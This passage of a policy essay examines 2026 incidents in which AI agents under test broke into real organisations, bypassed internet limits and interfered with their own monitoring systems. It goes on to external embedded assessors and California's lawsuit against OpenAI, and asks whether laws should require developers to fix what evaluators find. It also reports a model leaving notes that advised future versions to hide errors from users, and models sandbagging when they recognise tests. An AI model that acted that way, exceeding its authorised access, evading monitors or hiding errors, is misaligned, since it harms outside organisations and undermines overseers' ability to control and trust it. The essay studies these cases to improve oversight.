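Two more incidents came to light before the end of July, both in tests run by outside organisations. OpenAI (2026) described them on 4 August. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a hacking exercise on 25 July and deliberately gave the agents internet access. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the exercise. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved models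 from another developer, which OpenAI did not name. AISI thinks its instructions may have contributed, because it had not told the agents how they could use the internet.

Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for OpenAI, ran the other test. It had told the agents that they had no internet access, but it had set up the environment wrongly, so they could reach the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the evaluations and added safeguards. It also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

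After these two cases, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and how quickly testers must report an incident.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident, but the disclosure date doesn't show whether the breach came after the pause.

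OpenAI had a further incident after its first round of changes. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to interfere with the systems that monitored them, according to the Associated Press.

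### Why the incidents don't show that monitoring failed

The incidents became public in a different order from the one in which they happened, which can make them look like repeat violations under increasingly close inspection. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* counts the Australian case among a wave of admissions that came after that attack, so a reader of the news would have taken it for a new incident.

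OpenAI was also searching its records much more widely after July, and more monitoring finds more violations. The published counts also don't include the number of runs. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests in spring and has ten incidents, then runs 10,000 in autumn and has 40. The count has quadrupled, but the share of tests that go wrong has fallen from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. If the autumn models are also more capable, the developer's controls may have improved by more than that drop suggests. Without the number of runs and a fixed set of tests, nobody outside the developer can tell whether the risk rose or fell.

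The word "incident" also covers different kinds of events. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents attacked a company for two and a half days. AISI counted actions outside the boundary of an exercise, including one failed attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol that, as far as AISI knows, affected nobody. In Irregular's test, the model seems to have mistaken the real website for part of the simulation. AISI and Irregular had built those test environments, so the monitors were partly at fault in those two cases.

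Two developers also delayed models, though no regulator had ordered them to. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in the company's own tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). These corrections were costly, and the dye works in the deterrence model would have done far less without a sanction. If incidents had stopped afterwards, the pauses would have been part of the reason, and the effect of monitoring alone would still be unknown.

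In all three cases, the developer learned of the problem from an outsider or after an outsider did. A victim disclosed the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI traced it, and AISI and Irregular caught the agents in their own tests. These cases are a reason to want outside monitoring, whatever its effect on later violations.

### Flaws that OpenAI says it repaired

The closest example to monitoring without a required fix is a review that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and the computers they used never left the building. They found several new flaws, at least one of which could have left many of an agent's actions unmonitored, according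 to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it used, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The repair may well be complete, since OpenAI had its own strong reasons to want a working monitoring system and was expanding the system during the review. But like a Bangladeshi factory awaiting an engineer's inspection, OpenAI had reported a repair that no outsider had confirmed, and unlike the factory, it had no inspection due.

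The public could judge even less, because METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, while OpenAI received a 61-page report. They had also agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and couldn't disclose those redactions independently, though they said they expected more openness in future reviews.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes his two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other people's systems. The second is that its testing is a *public nuisance*, which in California means something that harms a community or a large number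 of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to International Business Times UK's summary of the complaint, OpenAI itself told the state that agents under test had escaped its control more than 80 times. These were not all confirmed attacks on outside companies, and the figure doesn't show how many harmed anyone. Bonta's office thinks the known cases "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, the Los Angeles Times reports.

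California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for each violation proven at trial. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit would owe $200,000. That is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, although a court might count violations differently and reach a much higher total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more than the penalties.

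Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. For the question of monitoring, this is the suit's most important request, because it would order a required fix. Complying could easily cost OpenAI more than the fines, as orders to invest did in US environmental enforcement. The order's wording would also matter, since Facebook's duty to correct weaknesses under its 2012 order had little effect while its assessors reported none.

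OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company's response since July was "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". *Misaligned* means that an agent acts against its developer's instructions or goals. Pusateri also pointed the Associated Press to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

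No court has ruled on this. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the conduct at issue is the agents' or OpenAI's. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the company can describe the attack as a technical failure of a kind that the whole industry is trying to prevent. Bonta argues that the violation was OpenAI's decision to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, which he says made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

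The distinction also determines what would count as a repeat violation. If each escape by an agent is a violation, OpenAI may have committed more than 80. If the violation is inadequate security, OpenAI may have committed only one, over a long period, and the test of improvement is whether its controls now meet a reasonable standard. I find the second reading more useful because a developer can comply with it. A developer can't promise that a new, more capable model will never do something unexpected, but it can meet a standard for how it contains the model.

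The suit could also make developers more reluctant to look for incidents. OpenAI had counted its own losses of control and reported the number to the state, and that number became the best-known line of the case against it. Other developers may decide it is safer not to count. New York employers who paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them had a similar reason for withholding them. But several states were already demanding information, and a company that keeps no count may have trouble explaining that to investigators. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that called for transparency from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

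### From company approval to publication rights

Earlier in the year, developers had much control over what outside evaluators could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

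METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access to models and free use of them. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, it therefore has no paying client to lose. But an unpaid evaluator can still lose the access it needs to do the work.

In September, after Anthropic pledged to bring in outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" too. An *embedded assessor* works inside the company for a period, with access to internal models, records or staff. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced its own pilot with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers;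 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that researches how models work internally.

| Assessor and developer | What it examines | Main limits on access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can redact narrow, predefined categories |
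| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also its monitoring | One training run, within agreed limits | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
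| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models and selected tests | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI and Goodfire have not defined | What it learns as the work proceeds |

*Reinforcement learning*, the subject of METR's first assessment at OpenAI, is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. A model trained this way can learn to earn the reward in ways its developer didn't want. Apollo will check for a related problem. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

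METR has the widest access at Anthropic. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about the excluded subjects. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR is the only evaluator on these terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

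OpenAI's terms differ between assessors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If an OpenAI employee tells them something important, they can publish it only if they can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

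Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI, unpaid, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce will also see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. This is a serious gap because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and readers of the report will learn nothing about the kind of model that caused the most trouble. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work.

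### Critics and companies on the new terms

Critics mostly compare OpenAI's pilot with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

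If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who has noticed a fault and fears for their job may therefore say nothing. By contrast, the Bangladesh Accord had a complaints system that let garment workers report hazards themselves. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He was also one of three safety employees OpenAI fired before it announced the pilot. He says Altman's September message was an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to walk back. Korbak knows the arrangements from inside, but he is not a neutral witness because OpenAI recently fired him.

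Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce published support the complaint. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and the kind of access to code that an employee studying the same questions would have.

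Mowshowitz is more positive. He calls the four assessors good choices and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. But he thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, and he compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This may make faults more likely to be fixed, because those researchers can change the training, which the employers who received bias audits in New York could seldom do.

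The companies have reasonable grounds for some of the limits. Anthropic says parts of its safety work could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive information, such as how it trains its models. Publishing a flaw in a monitoring system before someone repairs it is dangerous. OpenAI told the radio network NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's programme, says assessors will have deep access to some of the most sensitive models and tools that the company's researchers use.

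However, a rule against publishing employees' statements without the company's confirmation can hide embarrassing practices as well as secrets. Reuters reported in the CNA article that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish before the agreements. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and its final terms with METR show that a developer can give up its veto and still keep its model architecture private.

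### Does a finding oblige the developer to fix anything?

None of the agreements, as the companies and assessors have described them, requires the developer to fix what an assessor finds. Transluce published the most detailed terms, which cover access, payment, staff, disputes and redactions but include no deadline for fixes and no follow-up visit to check them. Disagreements can go up to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, but this procedure concerns the conditions of the assessment, so a finding that OpenAI accepts but does not fix would not obviously count as a dispute.

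The companies expect to make repairs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which was that developers should have time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols. Like the early notice that the face-analysis researchers gave, such a period gives the company a reason to act before the report appears. That reason is much weaker if the period has no firm end or if the public version never mentions the flaw.

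Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public. The access is comparable, but METR, unlike a Federal Reserve examiner, can't require a correction. Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed that even good access combined with a formal duty is not enough when nobody insists that problems be fixed.

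In the deterrence formula, embedded assessors mainly raise d, the chance that an inspector reports an existing fault. Publication rights raise R, the loss from bad publicity. At Anthropic, where METR can publish without a veto, both may now be quite high. At OpenAI, both will vary with the assessor and the model. The chance of a sanction (s) and its size (F) depend almost entirely on governments.

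### What the law requires after a finding

Of the laws that apply to frontier developers, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a fix. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a *systemic risk*, one that could do large-scale harm across the EU, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A provider that doesn't comply with a request risks a fine, but Article 93 sets no deadline for a fix. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026.

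California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers' own promises. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't require an outside audit. It can require a fix indirectly, since a developer that promises in its framework to correct a type of fault breaks the law if it doesn't. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face may not qualify under that heading.

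New York's RAISE Act follows a similar plan from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Another Californian proposal, SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the attorney general had approved. Certification would have given them some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models.

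OpenAI says its embedded assessments are part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised to have internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that ignored its auditor would break a public promise but not the law.

Suppose embedded assessors find a serious flaw in how a developer contains its agents, and the developer does nothing. The Commission could demand a correction if its own evaluation confirmed the flaw and the flaw posed a systemic risk. California could sue under SB 53 if the developer had promised in its framework to fix such flaws. Under the accord, the assessors could publish as much as their contract allowed.

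| Law or agreement | Who checks the developer | Must it fix a finding? | Who verifies the fix | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Yes, if the Commission requests measures | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Mainly the developer itself, which reports serious incidents to the state | Only if its own framework promises a fix | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
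| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private bodies approved by the attorney general, for developers that volunteer | Only to keep the certificate | The certifying body | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly the developer itself, under a new state office | Only if its own framework promises a fix | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
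| White House Accord | Outside auditors or evaluators working with the company | No legal duty | No authority with legal powers | None |

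## Whether the evidence carries over to AI developers

Most laws that cover frontier developers don't require them to fix what an outside evaluator finds. Nobody has measured how often AI developers repeat violations under such laws, so any forecast must rely on research about probationers, factories and banks. That research depends on six assumptions. Nearly all of them hold for drug testing and most hold for inspections, but few hold for AI developers. Some of these differences weaken the case for requiring fixes, and others strengthen it.

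### A known error rate

A laboratory can measure a urine test's error rate by running the test on samples with known contents. Inspections are less exact, but OSHA inspectors could estimate what share of violations they catch, and engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again.

Tests of AI models have no comparable error rate. If an evaluator can't get a model to break into a server, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right instructions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of AI companies, but accepts that short audits will miss abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out. Evaluators are also short of time and computing power, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

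A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) describes models that underperform on purpose (*sandbagging*) and models that present themselves as safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put this awareness at 1 to 2 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and at 20.6 percent for some experimental models. These figures are not error rates, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. But models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test, and less when researchers added it, which suggests that good test results overstate how safe a model is.

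Repeating a test normally makes up for its misses. If each urine test has a 50 percent chance of catching a regular drug user, the user has about a 3 percent chance of passing five in a row. But a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass five hundred, because every test would miss its bad behaviour for the same reason.

This matters less for finding a fault than for certifying that it has been fixed. If the logs show that an agent broke into a real server, the break-in happened, whatever the test's error rate, and a regulator has a sound basis for an order. Certifying the fix is harder, because a test that records only a model's behaviour can't distinguish a safe model from one that is safe only in tests. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to models' inner workings, though Apollo carries out such evaluations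 and would benefit from the access.

### A tested party that pays

Studies of companies are more relevant to AI developers than studies of drug testing. Quick jail stays reduced drug use among probationers in Hawaii and in the trial of men on parole, but this is poor evidence about AI developers because the person tested was also the person jailed. Pollution inspections are closer to the AI case, since the inspector tests a chimney and the company pays the fine. A court can fine OpenAI but not a model, so sanctions have to influence the managers who decide how securely to contain a model and when to release it.

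Unlike a chimney, however, an AI model can be trained to pass a particular test without its behaviour changing elsewhere. This weakens the case for any order that a developer can satisfy by passing a known test. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to train on auditors' test material without consent. They also suggest planting recognisable data in the tests so that auditors can later detect such training.

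### A fixed standard

AI developers have few outside standards like the legal limit for chromium or the list of drugs in a urine test, both of which will probably be the same next year. As Brundage and colleagues point out, existing regulations mostly require a company to have some safety policy, with few rules on what it must contain. An auditor can then check whether the company kept its promises, but this check is easier to pass for companies that promise less.

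According to a favourable article in Fortune (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would license outside organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. That would give auditors a standard to check against besides a company's own promises, but someone would still have to define "acceptable".

The models change quickly as well. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an average of about 110 days between major releases, so a yearly audit cycle would span about three of them. They expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, findings about the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, to last longer, and findings about who makes decisions to last longest.

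The lack of a fixed standard therefore weakens the case for detailed rules on model behaviour more than the case for rules on containment. For example, a rule that no agent may have internet access during a hacking test without written approval could apply to many generations of models.

### A known fix

Monitoring without a required fix assumes that a workable fix is already available. A dye factory with too much chromium in its water can buy a filter that engineers already know how to build. The assumption doesn't hold for drug testing, since Maricopa's drug court added treatment to testing without reducing recidivism.

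AI developers have both kinds of fault. If a test environment has an open internet connection, an engineer can close it. If a model tends to exceed its instructions, the developer can retrain it or add software that blocks harmful actions, but neither is certain to work. Gomez and colleagues note that such safeguards let some harmful outputs through, and that they become less reliable as people find new ways around them.

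For some faults, the only sure remedy may be to stop using the model, and a regulator can order this without knowing how to repair the fault. In Bangladesh, factories were not allowed to run a boiler with a critical defect until they had repaired it. The lack of a known fix weakens the case for ordering a particular technique, but not for restricting a model until someone has shown that it is safe. Withdrawing a model can cost a developer far more than a filter costs a dye works, though, so a regulator should have good evidence before ordering it.

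### Many similar parties

The trial of extra inspections in Gujarat covered 960 plants, but a similar trial of frontier AI developers might have only six companies. If a regulator randomly chose three of the six and required them to fix every finding, those three would have the three best records one time in 20 even if the duty had no effect, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. The best possible result would therefore only just reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

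Studying agents instead of companies doesn't solve this problem, because the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face all worked under the same developer's controls and so were not independent cases. Researchers could randomise within companies, for example by having outsiders recheck a random half of the minor faults that a developer reports as fixed. That would show whether the prospect of a recheck improves repairs, though the result might hold only at the companies studied.

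There are few AI developers, which makes the evidence weaker but required fixes easier to enforce. OSHA can visit only a tiny share of workplaces each year, but a regulator overseeing six companies could check every serious correction. Finding qualified people to do the checks would be harder. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI.

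### Harm that money can repair

One positive drug test usually means little harm to anyone else. A dye works can poison a river, but a court can estimate the damage and make the owner pay. Factory inspections are sometimes meant to prevent harm that no payment could make up for, such as the deaths at Rana Plaza. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover risks that include cyberattacks and biological weapons, which could cause more damage than any developer could pay for.

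Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $100 million. A $500 million fix would therefore be worth making for society but not for the developer. A larger fine can't close this gap, because the developer couldn't pay it. Insurers might close some of it by charging careless developers more, but some have begun to exclude harm from AI.

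This difference adds the most to the case for ordering developers to fix faults, because such an order works before any damage occurs and doesn't depend on whether the developer could pay for it. A low rate of repeat violations is also not enough if one violation could be catastrophic, because the developer then has to correct the fault before the first violation.

### From a finding to a verified correction

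Suppose a dye works is allowed to discharge up to 2 milligrams of chromium per litre, and an inspector measures 3. Now suppose an AI developer allows its agents to work only inside a test network, but in 6 of 1,000 runs an agent logs in to an outside server.

| Step | Dye works | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | A laboratory tests a second sample | Engineers check the logs and repeat the runs in isolation |
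| Limit the harm | The works reduces its discharge | The developer cuts the connection and suspends the agents |
| Find the cause | An engineer finds a worn filter | Engineers find an open connection, but are less sure why the agents used it |
| Correct the fault | The works replaces the filter | The developer closes the connection and retrains the model |
| Verify the correction | An inspector samples the water on several unannounced days | An outsider tries to get through the closed connection, then tests the retrained model |
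| Keep it corrected | The inspector returns after a change in production | The outsider tests again after a change to the model, its tools or its permissions |

An outsider can check directly whether the connection is closed, much as with the filter. The retraining is harder to verify. Even if it had no effect, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no violations in the next 500 runs. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the outsider would need about 3,000 runs without a violation. If the developer then ran the model a million times a month, a rate just below that level could still mean almost 1,000 violations each month. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

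A regulator could therefore set a short deadline for closing the connection and restrict what the agents may do until tests of the retrained model are convincing. If the retraining turns out to have failed, the agents will do much less harm as long as the containment holds.

### What an auditor could confirm

Outsiders can check an AI developer only as well as their access allows. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

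| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; mainly queries to one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safety policies | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; several systems, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
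| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; also inspections of computing hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word, so they could confirm that a plan to correct a fault exists but could hardly confirm that staff had carried it out. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could credibly verify a correction, because auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and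 compare its decisions with its policies. The costs of these audits are very uncertain.

The proposal would not require developers to fix the problems auditors find. Auditors would recommend corrections, and developers could make them before the results were published. A new oversight body could discipline careless auditors, but not developers that ignored auditors' recommendations. Pressure on developers would come mainly from customers, insurers and government purchasers. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out outside evaluations and could gain work from the proposal.

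Gomez and colleagues examine checks that a company could run internally. An internal audit team reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks, and it can follow a correction for months. After a serious incident, the team might repeat its audit every three or six months to confirm that the correction still works before the company changes or deploys more models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to decide who will assess their risk management and to report the results to the board.

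A board can order managers to fix a fault, which METR can't do. But if the board also prefers to release the model on time, nobody outside the company can overrule it. Internal audit is therefore useful for tracking corrections, but a poor substitute for an external requirement to make them.

### Reasons to expect similar behaviour

The evidence about companies' incentives is more likely to carry over to AI developers than any particular estimate. The percentage by which injuries fell after OSHA inspections with penalties is not a good prediction of how much mandated fixes would reduce AI incidents. But managers at AI companies also weigh the cost of a fix against the cost of leaving the fault, and publicity has already influenced some of these companies. IBM and Microsoft improved their face-analysis products after researchers published the error rates.

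Outside evaluators also have some of the same conflicts of interest as Gujarat's auditors, because they depend on developers for access and in many cases for money. Brundage and colleagues compare this with Enron, an energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before collapsing. They want research on other ways to pay evaluators, such as through insurers or a fund run by a regulator. Gujarat's trial, in which a central fund paid the auditors, is some evidence that such arrangements can help.

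Aviation may be a closer comparison than a dye works, since few companies make large airliners and one fault can kill hundreds of people. By the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator, in which 39 percent perceived undue pressure from management. Staff at an AI company who must confirm that a fault is fixed before a release could face similar pressure.

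Uncorrected findings can accumulate at an AI developer, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. A developer that receives 20 findings a quarter and corrects 15 of them will have 20 open after a year, and its next model may depend on the same faulty controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written procedures for incidents but did not patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited in 2017.

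### Objections to a required fix

Developers already have strong reasons to correct faults. A developer whose agent attacks outsiders can lose customers and face lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused valuable work in 2026 without being ordered to.

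These examples show that developers fix some faults voluntarily, but they probably make developers look more willing to do so than they are, because a developer that ignores a private finding has no reason to announce it. Developers also have the least incentive to fix a fault when the fix would delay a release and the harm would fall mostly on other people. Requiring fixes would make little difference to faults that developers would have corrected anyway, so the value of a requirement depends on the faults that are expensive to fix.

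Another objection is that regulators may order the wrong fix. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Brundage and colleagues warn that even requiring audits could burden developers without making AI much safer. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) calls the current way of developing AI standards harmful, which is a reason not to turn today's standards into binding orders too quickly.

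Farley and Lansang (2025) are more optimistic about regulation, arguing that government-mandated audits by professional auditors could make AI companies accountable without discouraging innovation. But a company can have the required audit and still ignore the result, so their argument doesn't settle whether fixes should be compulsory.

An order may require the wrong fix. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, could correct its liquidity test without having to hold more cash. An order can reduce this risk by stating the result the developer must achieve and leaving the method to its engineers. For the agents that left their test network, the order would require the developer to make sure they can't reach outside servers.

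The most serious objection is that a duty to fix faults could discourage developers from looking for or reporting them, as California's lawsuit may already do. Brundage and colleagues observe that bad publicity after an incident can lead developers to obscure safety information and evaluators to soften their conclusions. If reporting an incident could also bring an order to make expensive fixes, developers would have another reason not to report it.

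Brundage and colleagues discuss *safe harbours*, rules that reduce or remove penalties for a company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it promptly and corrects it. They would not cover serious violations or companies acting in bad faith. Safe harbours would make reporting less risky, but the developer would still have to pay for the fix.

Suppose a fix costs $10 million, and a developer caught hiding the fault must pay for the fix and a $100 million penalty. If the developer cares only about its average costs, hiding the fault is cheaper when the chance of discovery is below about 9 percent. Raising the penalty to $500 million lowers that threshold to about 2 percent. A safe harbour that waives the fine for honest reporting would not change either figure. Mandated remediation therefore needs a separate penalty for concealment, and evaluators or protected whistleblowers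 who can discover faults the developer hasn't reported.
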